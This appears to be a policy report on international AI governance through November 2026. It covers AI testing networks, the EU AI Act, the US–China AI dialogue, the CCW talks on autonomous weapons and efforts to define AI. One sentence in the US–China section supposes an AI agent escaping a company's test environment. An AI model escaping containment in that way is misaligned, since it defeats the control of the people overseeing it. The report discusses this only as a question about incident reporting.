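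The members have meanwhile published separate answers to questions they could not settle together. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods. According to UK AISI's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should still withhold details such as data on chemical and biological hazards, or a successful way around a model's safeguards. France advises evaluators with little money to start by asking which result would change someone's decision. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that most research tests models, while people use applications built on them. For example, a bank's chatbot may leak data because of the database connected to it, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

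### Testing as a legal power in the EU

The Network's document is not binding, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". This means a risk specific to such models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Because that is hard to establish in advance, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it.

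The US chip rules are based on a processor's speed, while this threshold is based on the total number of operations used to train a model. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, which allows for time spent waiting for data, performs 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A developer with slower chips can reach the same total by using more of them or training for longer.

A developer can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model, but compute is a rough guide to danger. Better data and methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older large one, and a finished model may perform much better if it gets more time to work on each answer. The Act therefore lets the Commission adjust the threshold and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also try to show that the model does not pose such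 risk.

Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's information is insufficient or if there is reason to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most other members of the Network still depend on companies' consent.

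The two approaches overlap in their methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires sound and reproducible evaluations. NAAIMES cites this requirement in its discussion of validity. The AI Office is a member of the Network, so methods that the Network's members agree on voluntarily could be used in an investigation that leads to a fine. A company might then argue in court about whether the evaluators kept the questions they used for tuning separate from the test questions.

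### New Delhi and the United Nations

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. They included China, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The declaration uses "secure" and "trusted" in preference to "safe", and supports voluntary measures led by industry. It mentions a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, but does not require testing a model before release. In separate voluntary commitments, AI companies promised to improve evaluations in different languages, which were the subject of the Network's second joint test.

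Governments at the United Nations kept the older vocabulary. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. In February 2026, 117 states voted for the list of members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The panel does not test models, though it could tell governments how far to trust tests run by others.

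The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcribes an almost three-hour session on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the phrase from the Assembly's resolution of March 2024. All member states can take part in the Dialogue, including China and the many countries that have no testing institute. But under its mandate the chairs summarise the discussion, so governments did not have to agree on a method or a limit.

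Some countries used the occasion to ask for a different kind of test. The research organisation IDinsight held a side event on evaluation with Kenya, the Gambia and others. Its account of the event, *Governing AI* (2026), notes that governments are adopting AI to sort patients in clinics, advise farmers and run social protection. A health ministry needs to know whether a system gives correct advice to its own patients, and a score on graduate-level science questions does not measure that. Kenya belongs to the Network and could raise this concern in the work on agents and complete systems.

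These forums agree on few points, but one is the need for better tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that the EU, China and the United States govern AI differently, but finds a growing consensus that current evaluations fall short. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which was written by many experts and keeps the word "safety" in its title.

### The US–China dialogue

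China is not in the Network, so it and the United States, the countries with the most advanced AI industries, had no joint technical body for testing. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. A channel run by economic officials can draw on the leaders' interest in a trade deal, but it can also suffer when trade relations worsen.

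President Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced further talks under different names. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) also attributes that name to the American side. Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes their purpose as an exchange of views on AI-related "risks and benefits".

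Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Under that definition, the American name would limit the talks to a future technology and leave out the models that both countries already sell. The Trump administration, however, prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as its term for AI in general. The difference in names therefore does little practical harm for now, though it could matter if one side later wanted to exclude an ordinary model from the talks. The leaders did not settle the question when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

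The governments also agreed in September to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, but neither side's announcement defined an incident. A cyberattack by an AI agent on a foreign hospital would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a government would report an agent that escaped from a company's test environment and did no damage. Reporting it early would help the other side prepare but would also reveal a weakness to a rival.

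In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They could do that without showing each other any model. The exchange might cover topics in the Network's best-practice document, such as how to keep test questions secret or detect cheating. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) wanted the talks to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

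News outlets reported two more understandings from the Shenzhen meeting. BigGo Finance wrote that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, although Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

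It is also much vaguer. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" in one sentence and "major" operations in another, and his quoted remarks do not define "involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Without a text, the Chinese government has not publicly committed to Bessent's wording, and his successors could refer only to a television interview.

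Wider relations between the US and China were uneasy. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought both governments might prefer to make progress on farm trade first, because AI and chips were more contentious.

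Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. United Daily News reported that they had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. In a commentary of 24 November, Abiri still described the round as due that month. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th or, if they did, discussed testing.

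## 2024 to November 2026: the text on autonomous weapons and the refusal to "negotiate"

The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent three years drafting provisions on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) without deciding whether they would become law. It agreed on a text in September 2026. Eleven weeks later, the convention's Review Conference failed to start treaty negotiations because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument.

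### How the rolling text worked

From the second session of 2024, the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had delegations work on a "rolling text", a single draft that he compiled from their proposals and rewrote after each round of comments. According to a United Nations transcript, he told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the work took 30 days of formal meetings over three years, plus numerous informal consultations.

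The chair divided the text into "boxes", each on one subject, as Varella (2025) explains in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Delegations could therefore argue about the characterization of LAWS without reopening the rules on accountability. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a revised first box on 3 September 2025 and further suggestions from the chair on 4 and 5 September. The chair also presented his changes to observers (campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the convention) in an online meeting, as Acheson (2026) describes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

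GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, opens with the condition that nothing has reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". A hesitant government could therefore accept a sentence provisionally and withdraw its consent if it disliked the rest. But any provision could also be changed up to the final night. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

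Support for a treaty grew during the drafting. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states. They included 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW cannot make decisions by majority vote.

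The last session was due to end on Friday, 4 September 2026. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a convention that extends the final day of a meeting until the work is finished. The group adopted its report after midnight, so some accounts date the adoption to 4 September and others to 5 September.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report contains a "working characterization" of LAWS. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes its opening. The wording differs from the December draft in several places:

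| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| Functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | A weapon still counts if someone uses it without causing deaths | Engagement "in a way that results in loss of life", with a further clause on effects |
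| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by a human being "operating the system" |
| Targets | A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets | The same for a set of potential targets, but with an exclusion for a "specific group of targets" |

Both versions require the system to identify, select and engage a target. The word "identify" narrows the class. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, defines autonomous weapons by only two functions, selecting targets and applying force to them, and the Pentagon's directive uses much the same definition. Suppose analysts mark twenty vehicles on a map as tanks, and a munition selects one of them and attacks it. Because people identified the targets, a government could argue that the munition is not a LAWS. It could not argue this if the text read "identify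 or select". In September 2025, delegations discussed other wording proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for these "critical functions", but the adopted report still lists all three.

The phrase "is capable of" has the opposite effect. A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch said the group understood the phrase to govern everything after it in paragraph 25, and that the group had considered defining LAWS by their design purpose or primary function but had not done so. His statement is in a United Nations transcript, which the UN makes by speech recognition and does not treat as an official record. Paragraph 25 therefore largely avoids the loophole that campaigners saw in "primarily designed" in the 1996 landmine protocol. A munition built to destroy radars can also kill the people operating them, so its owner cannot exempt it by describing it as a weapon against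 equipment.

Sari thinks the change to "operating together" may have widened the class further. A launcher is functionally integrated with its missile because the missile cannot fly without it, while a weather station that sends data to the battery is not, because the battery can fire without the data. Both might "operate together" with the missile. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it, so the combination that counts as a LAWS can change from one attack to the next. States that have to review new weapons for legality might then have to review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons. The chair told delegations that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari disputes this.

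Removing "in the execution of these tasks" may narrow the class again. In the December draft, the phrase tied the absence of human intervention to identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Without it, a government has slightly more room to count an intervention at another point, such as the launch. An intermediate draft quoted in a working paper by Sari (2026) already lacked the phrase.

### Two attacks on tanks

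The "specific group of targets" exclusion resembles the US directive, which treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the group it attacks. The exclusion's effect depends on what counts as a specific group.

In one attack, an operator gives a loitering munition the sensor profile of a tank and a ten-kilometre square to search. The munition finds fifteen tanks, selects one and dives at it. The operator chose only the type of target and the area. According to the chair, limiting a weapon to a "category or class of targets" does not exclude it from the characterization of LAWS if the system itself decides what to strike within that category, so this munition is a LAWS.

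In another attack, a reconnaissance drone films eight tanks on a road. The staff target the column, and a munition flies to the road and hits one of the eight. Nobody chose the individual tank here either, but the exclusion applies because the staff chose a specific group. The chair defined such a group as one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", and his example was a formation they had identified.

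Under his reading, "all radars in this area" would be a class of targets, which closes a gap in the American wording.

A harder problem remains, because the same munition could carry out both attacks. The characterization depends on what a system can do, while the exclusion depends on how people planned a particular attack. If capability decides, a munition that can search a whole area for tanks remains a LAWS even when its crew sends it at one column. The exclusion would then cover only weapons that cannot attack anything outside the assigned group. If the plan decides, an army could move the munition in and out of the rules from one mission to the next. The chair asked delegations to read the two sentences "together and consistently", which does not settle whether capability or the plan decides.

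The staff's identification of the group can also go out of date. If the column reaches a village and mixes with other vehicles before the munition arrives, the munition has to identify the group again and may strike a tank that was never part of it. The chair mentioned no limit on how old the staff's identification may be.

No delegation objected to his statement at that meeting. The statement is useful evidence of what the group meant, but it is not in the paragraph, so a government that wants a different reading can rely on the paragraph's wording alone.

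### From "context-appropriate human judgement and control"

Under the December draft, states needed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that their use of LAWS complied with international law. The phrase combined the American term "judgment" with the "control" that campaigners wanted, and "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of both to vary with the situation. States were to ensure this judgement and control through measures including a responsible chain of command; limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; and a means of deactivating the weapon in time.

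When the chair presented the adopted report, he spoke of "control and human judgment", a phrase Türkiye had used on the last evening, and did not mention "context-appropriate". In the December wording "human" describes both nouns, but in the chair's phrase it strictly describes only "judgment". A government could therefore argue that software can provide the control, for example by keeping a drone inside a set area, as long as a person exercised judgement earlier. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, reads the text as requiring "human control and judgment".

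The United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The December draft had included a similar provision asking states to ensure that a human assessed the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions.

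### "Shall", "must" and "should"

The December draft used "must" for several duties that states already have, such as ensuring accountability, and "should" for practices such as testing, training and reducing bias. One paragraph used "shall": states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). It made an exception for small numbers for training and countermeasures.

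The chair deleted the paragraph on manufacturing from his draft of 3 September because delegations could not agree on whether it should say "shall" or "should". According to a transcript of that day's meeting (United Nations, 2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. A government can now accept the text and still stockpile a weapon that it could never lawfully use. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but hoped to return to the subject in later talks.

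The wording on legal reviews of new weapons seems to have moved the other way, from "should" to "must". Türkiye listed the paragraph that mentions these reviews among those with "must", but stated that the word reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state already has them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the duty to review new weapons.

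Türkiye also declared that the text creates no new legal obligations, and that "control and human judgment" is not a new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It had a legal reason to say so, because customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, arises from general practice that states accept as law. If 128 states agreed that they "must" do something and none added a reservation, a lawyer could later cite the text as evidence of custom. Türkiye's statement makes that argument harder, at least against Türkiye.

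### What the final text left out

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and listed what delegations had removed:

| Removed | Earlier wording | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | Choices that engineers make before an army buys the weapon |
| International law other than IHL | "international law, in particular IHL" | Human rights law, for example when police use such weapons |
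| Ethical considerations | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Objections to a machine killing people even where the law allows it |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Requirements in the draft report of July 2026 | Proof that the weapon works as its users expect |

The terms in the last row were not in the December draft, so delegations both added and dropped them in 2026. A target-recognition program is reliable if it keeps recognising tanks in the conditions it will meet, and predictable if its users can foresee what it will do there. It is explainable if engineers can find out why it mistook a tractor for a tank, and traceable if records let investigators reconstruct what happened. On 3 September the chair kept a paragraph containing terms that some delegations did not consider agreed under IHL. These were probably the same four terms and, if so, delegations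 dropped them in the final two days.

The objection to including terms such as "explainability" was reasonable, because no treaty on the conduct of war defines "explainability" and an army cannot be sure how much explanation would satisfy an investigator. The chair responded by explaining the terms in the text. Deleting them removed both the uncertainty and the requirement.

The last-minute cuts also show that the consensus rule favoured states content with no text, because they could credibly threaten to block one and states that wanted a basis for negotiations could not. On the Thursday, Brazil warned that any further dilution would be "untenable", and Switzerland considered the draft a minimum. By Saturday the text was weaker and both had let it through.

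Before the final cuts, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had identified two larger omissions in the July draft. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed banning those triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It argued that a machine would have great difficulty recognising a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects.

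The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus, for example, is a military objective while it carries troops. An autonomous weapon instructed in the morning might strike the bus in the afternoon, after the troops have got off and it is protected again, whereas a tank would still be a military objective. Despite these omissions, both the ICRC and Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

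### The case that existing law is enough

A week after the GGE adopted its report, the Russian delegation told the preparatory committee that IHL fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control is important for compliance but wanted each state to decide its "specific forms and methods". The United States had long argued, similarly, that existing law is adequate and, according to The Straits Times, shares Russia's preference for national guidelines over binding international rules.

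The argument is strong in one respect, which is that an army that bombs a market with an autonomous weapon may violate the same rule as one that does so with a piloted aircraft, and a new treaty would not make the attack more illegal. Russia also argued that such weapons could reduce harm, in which case early prohibitions might prevent improvements.

It is weaker on what armies must do before an attack. Existing law forbids striking the empty bus, but has no specific rule against sending an autonomous weapon after buses or on how long such a weapon may search. If each government decides these matters for itself, two armies can use the same munition with very different safeguards and both claim full compliance. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law. The September text somewhat narrows the range of acceptable answers but, as Türkiye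 stressed, does not bind anyone.

### The night of the Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News reported that day in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates did much of the later drafting behind closed doors.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to conclude a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. A less ambitious proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 attracted more support. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what became of its wording:

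| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
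| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The supporters of a treaty had thus given up a guaranteed binding result before the final argument over the word "negotiate". Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well, although the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, using a different term for a treaty would not have won Russia's agreement while the text still said "negotiate".

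Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both governments for weakening the text. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian's reporting, diplomats said the Russians deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. According to the same summary, the United States proposed spending five years agreeing on a mandate, which would probably not have satisfied the majority. The accounts are compatible if the United States wanted an agreed outcome but not a treaty.

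Other governments besides Russia were also obstacles to a binding result. Khaama Press names Israel among the opponents, and RBC-Ukraine reports that South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Even if Russia had accepted "negotiate", these governments could still have resisted a protocol in 2028.

### What "elaborate" permits

The new mandate lasts two years. According to Anews, an expert group will draft the instrument and advise states on its legal status, for example whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

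The verb in the CCW mandate does not by itself rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. States negotiated for several years, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024. Delegations working under the CCW mandate can likewise draft articles, argue over definitions and write "shall" wherever they agree to it.

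The two mandates differ in the words around the verb. The cybercrime committee had to produce a "convention", which is a treaty, and could vote if consensus failed. The CCW group has to produce an "instrument", which can be a treaty or a declaration, and can do so only by consensus. A mandate for an "instrument" has led to a treaty before. In December 2002, CCW states gave an expert group a mandate to "negotiate an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and within a year they had adopted a binding protocol. However, the parties were much closer to agreement on the substance then than they are on autonomous weapons. The Guardian overlooks that protocol when it claims that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, though the protocol deals mainly with clearing up unexploded munitions.

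A mandate to "negotiate" would therefore have made less difference than the dispute over the word suggests, because Russia could have joined the negotiations and vetoed the result. But delegations would have been expected to work towards an agreement, so a government that refused every draft would have looked obstructive. Under a mandate to "elaborate", the same government can spend two years commenting on options, then recommend a non-binding text, and still fulfil the mandate.

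The mandate still goes further than earlier ones. The group had to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and it now has to develop the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and called the conference a missed opportunity.

### The votes in the General Assembly

In October 2026, a month before states in Geneva failed to agree on the word "negotiate", the UN General Assembly's First Committee in New York approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The committee deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, 84% of which are covered by that count. The 2025 resolution had received 156 votes in the committee.

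The increase of seven brings support back to about its earlier level, not to a record. The committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 with 164 votes, and another in 2024 with 161. Governments have kept voting in similar numbers even though the text has become more demanding since the 2023 resolution, which mainly requested a report from the UN Secretary-General. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the 2025 resolution.

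A vote in New York also commits a government to less than joining a treaty would. In September only 76 states had declared they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, and around 100 supported binding rules in November. These smaller figures better indicate how many might attend treaty talks outside the CCW.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments have twice left the CCW to ban a weapon:

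| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the CCW | Protocol revised in May 1996, without a complete ban | No negotiating mandate at the Review Conference of November 2006 |
| Start of separate talks | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
| Adoption of the treaty | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| Time needed | 11 months | 15 months |
| Major military powers that stayed outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

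The closest precedent for the situation in November 2026 is cluster munitions. After the 2006 conference failed, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, where states that opposed a treaty could stay away but could not block it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, as they did in that process.

Such talks could cover measures missing from the CCW text, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They could also bring in reluctant governments. Britain went to the 2008 Dublin conference hoping to keep some of its cluster munitions, but gave them up during the talks. A clause letting parties continue joint operations with non-members made it easier for NATO countries to join.

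Mines and cluster munitions are a less encouraging precedent when the weapons themselves are compared. They were physical objects with decades of documented civilian victims, and a government could prove compliance by destroying its stocks. An autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software. The cluster munition treaty also exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, partly because each submunition can detect and engage a single target. Its drafters treated a sensor that finds its own target as a safeguard, but negotiators on LAWS would have to decide when such a sensor makes a weapon more dangerous.

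Armed forces also value autonomy more than they valued cluster munitions in 2008. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* notes that few states are prepared to prohibit capabilities they increasingly see as the future of warfare. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have already left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. These countries are unlikely to accept a broad ban on weapons that keep working when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. They would be more likely to accept a treaty that prohibits a narrow class of autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

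Supporters could also use the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. For autonomous weapons, this route would include states outside the CCW and give a treaty more authority than one negotiated by a self-selected group. But opponents would take part from the start and could weaken the draft, though they could not stop the final vote.

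Neither route would bind the United States, Russia or Israel without their consent, and they are among the states whose weapons cause the most concern. The landmine treaty had some influence on non-members. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for many years without joining, but in 2024 it approved their transfer to Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have a similar effect, binding its members and making certain uses more embarrassing for other states, but a state that considered itself in serious danger might ignore it.

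The CCW's two-year mandate gives undecided governments a reason to wait until 2028. Others can start separate talks earlier, because states can attend both, as many did with cluster munitions. The separate treaty on those weapons came first, and the United States then promoted a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many of the munitions the treaty bans. The CCW's consensus rule had already helped to keep a ban out of the convention, and it also blocked the weaker protocol when about 50 states opposed it at the 2011 Review Conference.

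## Since 2019: attempts to write common definitions

The disputes over "control", "safety" and "negotiate" arose while governments were drafting declarations and mandates. Since 2019, several groups have worked only on vocabulary. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, gives the usual reason, which is that governments need common terms as a basis for cooperation even if their rules on AI differ.

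| Project | Method | Number of terms | Who accepted it | Known later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition, 2019, revised 2023 | Governments agree on one text | One, "AI system" | OECD members | EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention, American laws |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | National standards bodies draft and vote | More than 80 | ISO and IEC; standards bodies of 34 European countries must implement it | Other technical standards and vocabularies |
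| EU–US list, 2023 and 2024 | Experts compare EU and US definitions and write a joint one | 65, then 13 more | The experts, for a council of ministers | No law or treaty |
| Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries, from 2024 | American and Chinese experts each write their own | Several dozen on the American side | The experts only | No official text |
| UNIDIR studies, 2017 and 2020 | Researchers compare existing definitions | No fixed list | No government | American half of the Brookings–Tsinghua project |

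### The OECD definition, part by part

OECD governments began this work in 2018. They chose to define an "AI system" because it is more tangible than "AI" and easier to write policy for. OECD's *What is AI?* shows how they changed the 2019 text in November 2023:

| Part | 2019 | 2023 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of thing | "machine-based system" | The same | None |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Covers aims that a model picks up from its training data |
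| Operation | Not described | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Adds a test of how the system works |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Covers systems that write text or make images |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Makes the contrast clearer |
| Variation | Levels of autonomy | Levels of autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Covers systems that keep learning in use |

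Under the 2019 wording, a company could have argued that a language model was not an AI system because nobody had defined the objectives it learned from its training text. The OECD accepts that engineers may not know what those objectives are.

The word "infers" is the hardest to apply. Engineers normally use "inference" for the step in which a finished model turns an input into an output. In a March explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) extends it to the building phase, when software derives a model from data. The definition also covers older, hand-built systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Engineers gave it the rules of the game, but it found its good moves by reasoning about future positions. A payroll program that only multiplies hours by a wage infers very little, and most people would leave it out. The OECD sees a continuum between these cases, with no clear line. Its example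 is software that reads printed text, which uses textbook AI methods but which the public no longer thinks of as AI.

### Laws and treaties that copied the definition

The Council of Europe's AI convention uses the OECD's 2023 definition almost unchanged. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) attributes this to the quality of the OECD's work and the aim of harmonising terminology between countries. Each party may make the definition more specific in its own law, but may not narrow its scope.

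The convention shares the OECD's definition of an AI system but excludes national defence, so a program that picks targets for an air force is not covered even though it meets the definition. The drafters deliberately left other terms general. For example, they noted that "democratic institutions and processes" has no commonly agreed definition, and relied on features that all democracies have in common.

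The EU was finishing its AI Act when the OECD revised its AI definition. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the Act to include the new definition. The Act follows it closely, but describes a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had just dropped the phrase "operate with varying levels" because readers might think it meant one system whose autonomy changes over time.

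The European Commission then had to explain the Act's definition to companies. Its February 2025 guidelines exclude some basic data processing and simple statistical forecasting, while the OECD says its own definition includes simple systems. A shop's sales forecast could therefore count as an AI system under the OECD's definition but not under the Act's, although the two definitions are nearly identical.

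In the United States, Congress used the 2019 version in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Colorado followed the 2023 version in its 2024 AI law. An American company can therefore encounter both versions in domestic law.

Instruments in the other two fields do not rely on the OECD definition. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, which is close to the Pentagon's 2018 wording. That description depends on changing opinions about which tasks require intelligence. The chip controls hardly need a definition of AI, because officials can calculate a chip's Total Processing Performance without knowing what it will be used for.

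### ISO/IEC 22989

The broadest of these vocabularies comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI includes the national standards bodies of China and the United States. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Unlike in the CCW, a single country therefore cannot block it.

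ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) sorts its terms into seven groups, including data, neural networks and trustworthiness. Four of the groups together contain 80 terms. An annex compares its AI system life cycle with the OECD's. The two bodies still define an AI system differently, because the ISO/IEC definition refers to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD removed from its own definition a year later.

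The standard is voluntary, but other organizations have adopted it or drawn on it. European standards bodies approved it without modification in June 2023. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the European bodies' members in 34 countries had to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards by that December. NIST adapted the definition in its AI risk framework from the OECD and ISO/IEC. *AI Technology Concepts*, a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, also uses ISO/IEC 22989 as a source.

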